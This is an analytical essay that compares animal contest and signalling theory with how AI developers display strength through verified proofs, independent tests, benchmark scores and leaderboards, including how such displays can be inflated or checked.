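Suppose animals differ in endurance and each fights for as long as it can. If an animal that can last 10 minutes meets one that can last 9, the fight takes 9 minutes. If its next rival can last only 3, the fight takes 3 minutes. Fights are shorter when the difference in endurance is larger, but only because a larger difference usually means a weaker loser.

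Biologists call it "self-assessment" when an animal responds to its own condition and leaves once its losses reach a limit. The assessment games assume "mutual assessment", in which the animal compares itself with its rival.

In a model of self-assessment published by Oxford University Press, each animal commits a fixed share of its energy reserves to a contest and leaves once it has used that share. This strategy is stable if an animal loses little enough by competing, relative to the benefit, or if reserves vary enough between animals. The animals' reserves determine the winner before the contest begins, although neither animal can know who it will be.

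An animal can look as if it is comparing itself with a rival when it is not. Scientific American's *What Are Animals Thinking when They Face Off?* describes orb-weaving spiders whose males stop grappling during a fight and stretch out their long front legs side by side, as if measuring each other. If the loser had been comparing itself with its rival, the winner's size should have affected how long the contest lasted, but it had no effect. That result helped bring together the zoologists Phil Taylor and Robert Elwood, who investigated why the usual analysis had suggested mutual assessment. In 2003 they used simulations to show that an apparent effect of the difference in strength between rivals could come entirely from the loser's strength.

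They recommended examining the two animals separately. Under either kind of assessment, a stronger loser should make a fight longer. If the loser is also judging its rival, a stronger winner should make the fight shorter, because the loser finds out sooner that it is outmatched. Prenter, Elwood and Taylor applied this test to small crustaceans in *Self-assessment by males during energetically costly contests over precopula females in amphipods*. Contests lasted longer when the loser was heavier, but the winner's weight made no difference, which suggests self-assessment.

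*Difficulties remain in distinguishing between mutual and self-assessment in animal contests* (Briffa and Elwood, 2009) explains why even this test can fail. A stronger rival may inflict more damage, so the loser reaches its own limit sooner. Fights then become shorter as winners become stronger, even though the loser has judged only its own condition. Biologists call this cumulative assessment.

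| How the loser decides to leave | If the loser is stronger, the fight is | If the winner is stronger, the fight is |
|---|---|---|
| By its own losses, which its rival cannot increase | Longer | No different, or slightly longer |
| By its own losses, which its rival can increase | Longer | Shorter |
| By comparing itself with its rival | Longer | Shorter |

Researchers separate the last two cases by looking at what happens during the fight. In the sequential assessment game, animals keep intensity constant within each phase and escalate only between phases. If losses accumulate instead, intensity may rise or fall within a phase.

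When hermit crabs fight, for example, the attacker repeatedly strikes its shell against the defender's to drive the defender out. The vigour of this rapping both rises and falls as the contest goes on, so Briffa and Elwood think that cumulative assessment describes it reasonably well. Measurements of the crabs' energy reserves suggest that attackers and defenders may use different rules. In fallow deer, the rate at which bucks jump and clash head-on declines during a fight, which also fits self-assessment better than mutual assessment.

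A similar problem would arise in interpreting the behaviour of AI companies. Suppose a developer gave up frontier training soon after a rival released a much better model. It might have compared the two companies' prospects and decided it could not win, or it might have lost so many customers to the rival that it could no longer afford to continue. The display of strength itself would have ended the contest only in the first case.

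### Which kind of assessment the evidence favours

Some animals do respond to their rivals. *Giant Australian cuttlefish use mutual-assessment to resolve male-male contests*, a 2015 conference abstract, reports laboratory contests in which body length predicted the winner. In *Zebrafish aggression on the sub-second time scale*, the larger fish won 20 of the 25 fights with a clear winner. Fights were shorter when the larger fish was bigger, but the smaller fish's size had no clear effect. Endurance alone cannot explain this pattern, but damage inflicted by the larger fish might.

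*Neolamprologus pulcher*, a cichlid that lives in groups, shows a pattern that fits neither category neatly. *Rules of engagement for resource contests in a social fish* found that the opponent's size influenced when a fish gave up, but the fish's own size did not. Rivals of this species are likely to remain in the same group and compete again.

In *All by myself?*, Pinto, Palaoro and Peixoto (2019) pooled results from many species and found that contests generally last longer when the loser is stronger, with no consistent effect of the winner's strength. The result was similar whether or not a species fights with physical contact.

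Contests between equally matched rivals provided another test. If animals assess each other, two strong rivals should take no longer to settle a contest than two weak ones, because the difference in strength is the same. If each relies on its own endurance, contests between strong rivals should last longer, as *Modelling animal contests based on spatio-temporal dynamics* explains. Pinto and colleagues found that these contests do last longer. They concluded that most species follow self-assessment, but noted that behaviour in most species also conflicts with some assumptions of the self-assessment models.

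The latest meta-analysis, published by Massote and colleagues in May 2025, covers 36 species and 80 estimates of how strength affects the length of a contest, half of them for winners and half for losers. Most of its data came from the earlier meta-analysis, so the two are not independent.

Massote and colleagues expected costly fights to favour mutual assessment, since an animal that leaves early avoids the most damage. They counted a species as having costly contests if rivals used weapons on each other. In the 22 species with weapons, however, fights on average lasted longer when the loser was stronger, and the winner's strength had no consistent effect, which is the pattern of self-assessment. Of the 14 species with less costly contests, five appeared to use self-assessment, five appeared to use mutual assessment, and four fitted neither.

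These are averages, and individual samples varied widely. Mantis shrimps, for example, have dangerous weapons and do seem to assess their rivals. But the evidence as a whole favours self-assessment, especially in the species where fighting does most harm. This weakens the premise of the analogy with AI. An AI developer that behaved like most of these animals would stop when it ran out of money, computing power or willingness to take risks, and its rivals' benchmark results would have little effect on that decision.

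Massote and colleagues suggest that weapons evolve where losers have few other chances to reproduce. This may explain why animals with dangerous weapons do not judge their rivals more carefully. As in Grafen's desperado effect, they have to fight whoever the rival is. Male damselflies, by contrast, have no weapons, and those that lose a mating site can look for another territory or try a different way of mating. Some damselfly species do assess their opponents. On this account, the gap between what winners and losers get determines both how harmful the fights are and whether animals pay attention to displays.

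If the same is true of companies, displays would have the least influence in a race where the runner-up gets almost nothing. But this explanation is still a conjecture, because biologists lack good comparisons of the lifetime reproductive success of winners and losers in species that use different kinds of assessment.

Another possible explanation is that animals cannot gather information about a rival while grappling with it. Animals with larger weapons may also be better at withstanding a rival's weapons, as in fiddler crabs, whose stronger claws have tougher shells. In either case, animals with weapons could rely on their own endurance even if losing a contest did little harm to their prospects. *The influence of experience on contest assessment strategies* also raises the possibility that animals need several contests before they become good at judging opponents.

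Animals may also change their method of assessment during a contest. Chapin, Peixoto and Briffa (2019), in *Further mismeasures of animal contests*, argue that biologists should stop trying to assign each species a single method, because the method can differ between individuals and between encounters. In some species studied phase by phase, rivals assess each other while they only display, then switch to self-assessment once they start to use their weapons.

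## What keeps a display honest

An animal that only looks large can mislead a rival that gives way to larger animals. A mane or a ruff of hair can make an animal look larger, and may take fewer resources to grow than real size does. Maynard Smith and Parker called a feature a bluff if it raises apparent strength more than real strength. They asked whether bluffers could spread through an honest population, and whether animals that saw through the bluff could then spread too.

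### When bluffing pays

Their model begins with animals that judge relative size correctly, in a population where the larger rival always wins a fight. An injury does more harm than the prize does good, so a is above 1. As in the earlier models, each animal escalates against a smaller rival, retreats from a larger one, and escalates with probability 1/a against an equal. Then a mutant appears that looks one size class larger than it is. Animals of its own size retreat because they see a larger rival, and animals one class larger escalate only some of the time because they see an equal.

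A "pessimistic" bluffer acts on its true size, and an "optimistic" bluffer acts on its apparent size. If winning is worth 20 and injury costs 100, as in the earlier examples, their average payoffs are:

| True size compared with rival | Honest animal | Pessimistic bluffer | Optimistic bluffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Equal | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| One class smaller | 0 | 8 | 5.6 |

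The pessimistic bluffer never gets into a fight. It escalates only against animals that are really its equals or smaller, and they retreat. Against a larger rival it displays, and has an even chance of the prize if the rival displays too. If P is the proportion of contests between equals, its average advantage over an honest animal is

PV/a + (1 − P)(1 − 1/a)V/4.

This is positive for every P and every a above 1, so a pessimistic bluffer can always invade.

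The optimistic bluffer takes more risk, because it sometimes escalates against a larger rival and is certain to lose if that rival escalates too. When injury reduces the payoff by 100, apparent equals escalate so rarely that the bluffer still gains. When injury reduces it by 30, they escalate two-thirds of the time, and the bluffer loses 7.8 on average in contests with larger rivals. In that case, it can invade only if more than about 19% of contests are between equals, where its bluff wins the whole prize. If more than a third of contests are between equals, it can invade however much injury reduces the payoff. If no contests are between equals, it can invade only when a is above 1 + √2, or about 2.4.

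### When seeing through a bluff pays

Maynard Smith and Parker then considered a population that acts on apparent size, and introduced a mutant that can see real size. The mutant has an advantage in a hidden mismatch, a contest between animals that look equal but are not. It knows whether to fight or leave, and gains V/(2a) on average.

The same ability does harm in a false mismatch, where two equal animals look unequal. Other animals let appearance settle such a contest. The mutant sometimes fights a rival that looks larger and expects it to retreat. At other times it merely displays when its own appearance would have won it the whole prize. On average it loses (1 − 1/a)V/2. It can therefore invade if

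a < 1 + (frequency of hidden mismatches)/(frequency of false mismatches).

If hidden and false mismatches are equally common, a must be below 2. When a is 5, hidden mismatches would have to be more than four times as common as false ones. Where injury is serious, an animal may do better to respect a false appearance than to challenge it, because its rivals also respect that appearance. Apparent size then settles contests by convention, much as ownership can.

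A population may therefore keep bluffing even though its members could evolve the ability to detect bluffs. But acting on real strength is also stable once established, and Maynard Smith and Parker expected most populations to evolve this behavior.

Some mantis shrimps bluff successfully. Mesterton-Gibbons and Adams, writing in American Scientist, describe a species that lives in cavities in coral rubble and threatens intruders with its claw-like appendages. A shrimp that has just moulted cannot fight, yet it threatens more often than other shrimps. It often drives off much stronger intruders, which cannot see that it has moulted.

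In one model of these contests, making a threat leaves a cavity's resident more vulnerable if a stronger intruder attacks. At the stable outcome, the weakest and strongest residents threaten, but those in between do not. The weakest take the greatest risk but also gain the most, since they have no other way to keep the cavity. Intruders can still benefit from retreating when threatened, even though some of the residents that threaten are helpless.

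### Index signals

One defence against bluff is a display that depends physically on the quality it shows, which biologists call an index signal. A standard example is the resonances of a stag's roar, which depend on the length of its vocal tract. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, trace the idea partly to a 1985 paper by Magnus Enquist, who also co-developed the sequential assessment game. Enquist distinguished displays that some animals cannot perform from displays that any animal could choose to make.

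It is hard to prove that an animal cannot fake a display. A weak stag may be physically unable to roar like a strong one, or it may be able to but suffer more from the effort. Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025) write in *A general signalling theory* that supposed examples of physical constraints remain untested, and that researchers may have no way to tell these two explanations apart. A constraint also needs explaining, since animals might evolve a way round it.

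### Handicaps

Amotz Zahavi, a biologist at Tel Aviv University, proposed in 1975 that some displays are reliable because they handicap the animal that makes them. A peacock that survives with a huge train has shown that it can bear the burden. Two years later Zahavi added that animals adjust their displays to their condition, and that the same display burdens a weak animal more than a strong one. A gazelle that sees a predator, for example, may leap high several times before it flees. A weak gazelle that leapt as vigorously as a strong one might have too little strength left to escape.

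In 1990 Alan Grafen published a mathematical model of this kind. In its main example, a male of quality q that displays at level s survives with probability qˢ, where q is between 0 and 1. His expected number of offspring is this probability times his success in mating. Suppose q is 0.7 for a strong male and 0.5 for a weak one. One more unit of display reduces the strong male's chance of survival by 30% and the weak male's by 50%. If the extra display makes either of them 60% more successful at mating, the strong male's expected offspring rise by 12% and the weak male's fall by 20%. Only the strong male should display more, so females can judge quality from the display.

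The economist Michael Spence had already used almost the same reasoning to explain why employers value education. A degree can reveal ability even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as less able students need more time, money or effort to earn one.

### Conventional signals

A display that takes no effort to make can also be honest if a liar risks attack. Enquist's 1985 paper included a model in which weak and strong animals choose between two such signals. Hurd (1997) developed the model further in *Is Signalling of Fighting Ability Costlier for Weaker Individuals?* Biologists call these signals conventional because nothing in their form ties them to strength.

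In Hurd's game, half the animals are strong and half are weak. Each knows its own strength but not its rival's, and a strong animal always beats a weak one. The two rivals signal at the same time, each showing either A or B. Each then attacks immediately, flees, or pauses before attacking. The pause gives the rival time to flee unharmed.

The honest strategy is to show A if strong and B if weak. An animal then attacks a rival that shows the same signal, flees from one that signals greater strength, and pauses before attacking one that signals weakness. C(0) is the cost of fighting an equal, and C(1) is the cost to a weak animal when a strong one attacks it, even if it flees. Against rivals that play honestly, the payoffs are:

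| Animal | Against a strong rival | Against a weak rival |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, shows A | V/2 − C(0) | V |
| Weak, shows B | 0 | V/2 − C(0) |
| Weak, bluffs with A | −C(1) | V |

The bluffer frightens off other weak animals and takes the whole prize. But strong rivals see an apparent equal and attack at once. Since the two kinds of rival are equally common, bluffing fails if V − C(1) is less than V/2 − C(0), which means

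C(1) − C(0) > V/2.

Suppose the prize is worth 20 points, each animal loses 4 in a fight between equals, and an animal attacked by a stronger one loses 20. On average, an honest weak animal gains 3 points and a bluffer gains none. If the attacked animal loses only 12, the bluffer averages 4 points, so weak animals do better by bluffing and the display stops being honest.

Strong animals could also cheat by showing B and then attacking. They gain nothing by this as long as fighting a weak animal has some cost, C(−1), because an honest strong animal wins the same prize without a fight. A strong animal also has no reason to signal weakness and flee, because the model requires V/2 to be larger than C(0).

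In this game, equals always fight even when signals are honest, and half of all contests are between equals. These fights keep the signals reliable, because bluffers are deterred only by strong animals that attack apparent equals. Even then, with the numbers above, bluffing is advantageous if fewer than about 41% of rivals are strong.

AI companies' claims that take little effort to make would be reliable for the same reason only if somebody tested them and a false claim seriously damaged the company that made it. Exaggerating would be safer for a company if most of its rivals couldn't test its claims.

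Hurd then added a cost, H, to signal A and found that a large enough cost discourages strong animals from using it, even though bearing the cost might seem to prove their strength. If C(−1) is 2 in the example, strong animals use A only while H is below 1. Above that, they do better with the free signal, because they can beat weak rivals at little cost anyway. Weak animals gain more by avoiding fights, so they would accept a cost of up to 3 for a signal that prevents strong rivals from attacking. When H is between 1 and 3, the only stable honest arrangement is therefore one in which A means weakness.

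This result applies to contests where both animals signal at once over a small prize, such as a few seeds at a bird feeder. Most handicap models instead describe one animal signaling and another responding, as in courtship.

### The dispute over handicaps

Grafen concluded that his 1990 model had vindicated Zahavi, and that honesty requires waste. Penn and Számadó reply that the model supports only Zahavi's later idea, that a display reduces a weak animal's survival more than a strong one's. In the model, strong males display as much as benefits them. Weak males display less because displaying more would reduce their survival by more than it improved their mating success. This net loss deters weak males from cheating, and no male suffers it while all of them are honest.

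Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, proved a more general result for games in which one party signals for a resource and the other decides how much to give. Honesty is stable if the signaller would lower its fitness by asking for slightly more or less than the amount that suits the receiver. This condition does not determine how much fitness an honest signaller loses by displaying. It may lose a lot or none, or it may even gain fitness from a display that the receiver ignores.

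In earlier models, honest signals were costly because of two added assumptions: a more intense signal always costs more, and the weakest animals send no signal and incur no cost. The 2023 paper accepts that these assumptions may be realistic, so honest displays could often be costly in nature, even though the cost is not what makes them honest.

Some observations fit this view. Peacocks with longer trains take off faster, and young birds spend less energy on begging calls than biologists once assumed. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* tested the idea in a signalling game with human players. Players signalled honestly whenever the balance of gains and losses differed suitably between types of player, whether honest signals were costly, free or profitable.

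Part of the dispute is about what "costly signalling" means. Grafen, writing with Biernaskie and Perry in 2014, described the potential cost of faking a signal as the fundamental point of costly signalling theory, even where honest animals pay very little. Fraser, in *Costly signalling theories*, argues that the theory should also include signals that stay honest because others punish liars. Hurd's free signals count under these definitions.

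In *The balance model of honest sexual signaling*, Fromhage and Henshaw (2022) accept that displays use resources that could go to survival, but they reject the description of displays as handicaps. An animal's fitness depends on mating success multiplied by survival, so it does badly if it neglects either. Animals in better condition can put more into both, so larger displays tend to come from them.

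Displays may also be only partly honest. Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, simulated a game in which both handicaps and partly honest signals were possible, and found that partly honest signalling was far more likely to evolve than handicaps. A display can therefore be informative on average and still mislead in particular cases.

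### The cost of faking

Critics and defenders of costly signalling theory agree that a cheat must lose more than it gains. The way to judge a display is therefore to ask what a weak party would have to pay to send the same one. István Zachar, one of the critics, proposes much the same test in HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *Why are some animal and human signals honest, while others are deceptive?* He would count whatever else the faker could have done with its resources. A display separates strong from weak if

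cost of producing the fake + expected penalty for faking > gain from appearing strong.

A display stays honest when a weak party would lose more by faking it than it would gain. An index signal is prohibitively hard for the weak to fake, and a handicap takes more resources from the weak than from the strong. A conventional signal relies on the penalty for bluffing. The amount the strong party spent on its own display is not part of this condition.

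Suppose an AI developer spends $100 million on a demonstration. If a much weaker company could produce the same demonstration for $1 million without being found out, the display is weak evidence of strength. Another display might cost a strong developer almost nothing and still be convincing, because a weaker company would have to build an equally capable model to match it.

The penalty for faking also depends on how much the faker has left to lose. Animals close to death sometimes increase their sexual displays, since they have little future to protect. Likewise, a developer that expected to run out of money within months might exaggerate its results when a secure company would not.

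## What AI developers show, and how far it can be checked

AI developers' displays differ greatly in how easily a weaker company could fake them. Many are scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. Others are demonstrations, in which a developer shows its model doing something new. The table lists displays roughly from hardest to easiest to fake.

| Display | Who controls it | What a weaker developer would need to fake it |
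|---|---|---|
| Computer-checked proof of an open problem | The developer picks the problem, but anyone can check the proof | A proof from somewhere else, such as human mathematicians |
| Test by a government body or independent firm | The tester | Advance knowledge of the test, or somebody else's model |
| Place on a public leaderboard | The leaderboard compares the models, but the developer may pick which version to enter | Many entries, or training on similar questions |
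| Score in a launch announcement | The developer | A favourable choice of tests and settings |
| Staged demonstration | The developer | Human help, or many unreported failures |

### Proofs that a computer can check

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. As SiliconANGLE (2026) noted of an earlier OpenAI release, Lean either accepts or rejects a proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it.

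A reader still has to check that the code states the same theorem as the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about using Lean in mathematics, shows two lines of code that appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 makes the statement false.

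About 45% of OpenAI's papers came with some Lean code. By Xena's count, 290 theorems have code, but for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI never said that it did. One of these papers contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the code verifies only a corollary.

Checking can also take a lot of computing power. When Anthropic wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean, a blogger who tried to compile it ran out of memory. Anthropic had to give the blogger temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

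The errors found so far have been in manuscripts that had no Lean version. OpenAI withdrew three such manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on.

Lean cannot show who or what found a proof. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Within days Thomas Bloom, who maintains the standard list of these problems, pointed out that the model had only found solutions already in print. Weil deleted the post, as Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026) recounts. Checking the proofs would not have exposed the false claim, because the published solutions were correct; it was exposed because an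 expert knew where to look. In May 2026 Bloom put his name to a paper confirming that an OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture of Erdős from 1946.

Human help is harder to detect. In February 2026 OpenAI tried all ten problems in First Proof, a challenge that tests whether AI can produce checkable proofs at research level. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes the attempts. The models worked with feedback from experts, although the rules exclude human mathematical input, so outsiders could not tell how much of the work was the models' own. OpenAI released ten proofs in August, and its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that the model generated the mathematical arguments while people helped to prepare the manuscripts and the Lean code, but outsiders cannot check this either.

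The October release is more convincing because of its size. A company might secretly hire mathematicians to solve one open problem, but it probably couldn't do so for hundreds. To match the release, a developer would probably need a model about as capable as OpenAI's, which makes the release close to an index signal.

The number of failures also matters. Ten solved problems could come from a model that succeeds once in ten attempts or once in a thousand. Willison (2026) noticed that in August OpenAI put the price of each proof at under $2,000 but did not reveal how many problems it had tried without success. OpenAI disclosed this in October. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the model had received about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9% of them.

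A newer benchmark, described in Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, removes most of these gaps. It consists of 68 significant Erdős problems that were open in August 2026. Bloom chose the problems, their statements are already written in Lean, and each AI system has a fixed budget for proving or disproving them. A developer therefore cannot pick convenient problems, misstate them or leave out its failures.

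### Tests that somebody else runs

On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that a model has to break into. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps. Its earlier networks contained a weakness for models to find, but this one had no planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for three OpenAI models:

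| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute ran the test, so OpenAI could not publish its best run and hide the rest. A weaker developer could have matched the result only by learning the network's layout in advance or submitting another developer's model.

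The result is less informative about real attacks because the models worked with their cyber safeguards switched off, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. The test also does not rank OpenAI against its rivals. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives results on this network only for OpenAI's models, although the institute expects to test other companies' models in future.

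An earlier round of the institute's independent testing compared models from two rival companies and found them almost equal. In April 2026, according to Digital Today, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the institute's hardest tasks and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 68.6%. Both models also completed a simulated attack on a company network, which again had no active defences.

### Scores that developers choose

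OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and called it the world's most intelligent model. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI advertised a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, gives two scores for the same model, 99.9% and 62.7%.

The two scores differ because of the "harness", the software that connects a model to the test. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to. The other harness also preserves its reasoning between requests. Both scores are real, and a customer whose software preserves the model's reasoning may care more about the higher one. But a rival that compared 99.9% with its own result on the standard harness would greatly overestimate OpenAI's lead.

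A developer can also leave out results. OpenAI published no score for Astra on GDPval, its own benchmark of economically valuable work (EconoTimes, 2026). Outsiders cannot tell whether the omission has an innocent explanation.

OpenAI's claim about GPT-6 Astra was true by one independent measure but false by another. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) scored the model at 61 on an index that combines several tests, the same as its predecessor and five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. It came first on Epoch AI's index, with 166 against 164 for Fable 5.1. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found that it led in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 by three points in software engineering.

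Public leaderboards look harder to manipulate, because the developer does not do the scoring. On Chatbot Arena, a user writes a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The leaderboard turns these votes into a score for each model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about two million of these comparisons and found that an undisclosed policy let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. (Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard.)

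To see how much this could help, they secretly entered the same model twice. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score is the model's real standing plus a random error, so the highest of several scores tends to be too high. The margins of error were about 20 points either way. If these are 95% intervals, the standard deviation is about 10 points, and the best of 27 identical entries would score about 20 points too high on average. Scores can vary more when the versions really differ. Two variants of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them.

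Developers can also bluff, in Maynard Smith and Parker's sense, by training on material that resembles the test. Singh and colleagues trained versions of one model on different amounts of Arena data. Raising the share of this data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on a test with similar questions from 23.5% to 49.9%, but barely improved its performance on other tasks.

In the extreme case, a test's questions and answers leak into the training data, and a model can score well from memory. Testers respond by keeping questions or answers secret. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight to private tests to prevent gaming. By late October private questions or answers accounted for 60% of its index. The best closed model's lead over the best open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, had grown from 3 points to 12. Leaked questions could explain that change,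 but so could changes to the tests, because Artificial Analysis had replaced or upgraded several of them at the same time.

### When everyone scores near the top

Even an honest test can't separate rivals that can all solve nearly everything in it. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026) reported that it had also solved the last remaining problem in the set that no AI had solved. The test can still show that a developer is far behind, but two models that both score 98% could differ greatly on harder problems.

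When two models both pass a test, another measurement or a harder test can sometimes distinguish them. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved Zero Energy in every completed run, but the newer model took a little over a third of the time. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results from a cybersecurity benchmark with four levels of difficulty. The success rate rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra on the easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges at the top level, so the benchmark can still measure further improvement.

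Animals in the sequential assessment game switch to another kind of trial when the current one reveals little more. AI testers have to do the same, but they may get very little use out of each test. The models solved Zero Energy the first time the institute tried them on it. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that he had expected the test to last much longer.

A model with a high score can also be unreliable. If it has an independent 97% chance of success on each try, for example, it would succeed five times in a row only about 86% of the time. A rival that saw only the single-try score would overestimate how well the model could handle a long task in which every step has to be right.

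Knowledge scores have a similar weakness. GPT-6.2 Astra has the second-highest accuracy on a factual knowledge test described in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), but when it could not answer a question correctly, it guessed 59% of the time instead of declining to answer.

### What a verified result says about strength

A verified result proves that a developer has a model with a certain ability. Strength in a race also includes computing power, money and the speed of research, and the result is weaker evidence of these.

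The October proofs took very little computing power. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average proof at about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. If the failed attempts took as long, all 4,000 problems needed about 12,000 hours, a trivial amount for a company of OpenAI's size. Building the model must have taken far more computing power, but the proofs do not show how much, or how much OpenAI has left for the next model. Similarly, a stag's roar reveals the animal's size but not its energy reserves, which often decide when a contest ends.

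A result in one field may be evidence of general ability. The UK institute increasingly sees skill at cyberattacks as a by-product of broader improvements in autonomy and programming, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. But cyberattack and programming results don't always improve together. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy much faster than its predecessor, yet Artificial Analysis found no improvement in its score for writing software. Programming skill is probably the better guide to how much a model can speed up its developer's own research.

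The GDPx benchmark, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, comes closer to measuring what matters in a race because its eleven fields include chip design and recursive self-improvement. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but considered it bad at software engineering. Even a perfect score on research tasks would not show how many copies of the model a company could afford to run on its research. A rival might learn more about that from audited accounts and computing contracts.

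### Customers, investors and governments are watching too

In the animal models, a display is aimed at one rival, but an AI launch has a much wider audience. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, points out that a single public signal can mean different things to workers, competitors, consumers and regulators. OpenAI rates both Astra models as "Critical" for cyber capability, a rating that the government test supported. A rival may see that rating as proof of strength, a recruit as a reason to apply and a government as a reason to intervene.

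OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra shows the model filling in a tax form, searching for an apartment and finding low-carb snacks, and it quotes a satisfied customer. The page was plainly not written mainly for rivals such as Anthropic or Google, which would learn little from it because OpenAI selected the examples and weaker models might manage the same tasks. Customers may still find the examples useful.

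Because of these other audiences, exaggeration can be profitable even when rivals ignore it. Suppose an inflated score would bring a company $50 million from customers and investors, with a one-in-five chance of exposure, which would cost the company $100 million. The expected penalty is $20 million, so the company gains $30 million on average. Rivals who know this should discount honest scores as well.

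Competitors can buy access to a released model and run their own tests, so a false claim about it is unlikely to deceive them for long. It might continue to mislead investors, who have less time and expertise. Claims about unreleased models are harder for anyone to check.

Political scientists have studied how governments make their statements believable under similar conditions. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, defines a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender will lose something if it backs down or breaks its word. One method is "tying hands", making a commitment in public so that breaking it damages the sender's reputation. A developer does something like this when it announces a score and promises to release the model soon, because buyers will then discover any exaggeration. CSET is mainly concerned with signals of intention, though, and a developer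 can be sincere about its plans but wrong about its strength. CSET also warns that officials who lack the context to assess the technology may misread signals from companies.

### How close the leading developers are

By late 2026, the three leading American companies had very close scores in independent tests. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives Anthropic's best public model 65 points on the index, against a median of 40 for comparable models. OpenAI's score is 62, five points higher than GPT-6 Astra's.

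| Independent measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, November 2026 | 65 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 62 (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 60 (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
| Epoch AI index, after GPT-6 Astra's launch | 164 (Claude Fable 5.1) | 166 (GPT-6 Astra) | – |
| UK institute's hardest cyber tasks, April 2026 | 68.6% (Claude Mythos Preview) | 71.4% (GPT-5.5) | – |

A gap in points is easier to interpret when converted to time. OpenAI gained its five points in the two and a half months between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. At that rate, three points equal about six weeks, and the 12 points between the best closed and open-weight models in October would equal about six months. These estimates are crude because a point may be harder to gain at the top of the scale and release dates do not show when a company finished its work. Still, they are consistent with Amodei's view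 that the leading American companies are usually only months apart.

The ranking also depends on how much a user is willing to pay. Fable 5.2 averages $26.54 and 44 minutes per task in the index, making it one of the slowest and most expensive models that Artificial Analysis lists. OpenAI's models offer the best results at most lower prices.

Which developer leads also depends on the test. In November, Anthropic led the main index and OpenAI led GDPx, while GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 79 points to 75 on a test of how well models plan and act in the physical world. A ranking can settle a contest only if the rivals accept it, and Anthropic and OpenAI can now each point to a respectable independent test that it leads.

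## What a display gives away, and why strength is hidden

A developer that studies a competitor's demonstration may become stronger, whereas a stag that hears a rival roar only learns how large the rival is. In the earlier model of unequal rivals, suppose that the winner gains 100, the loser loses 60, and the stronger developer would win 70% of the time. The weaker one would lose 12 on average by racing, so it should retreat. But if the display helps the weaker developer enough to lower its rival's chance of winning to 55%, it would gain 12 on average and should race.

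### How demonstrations help rivals

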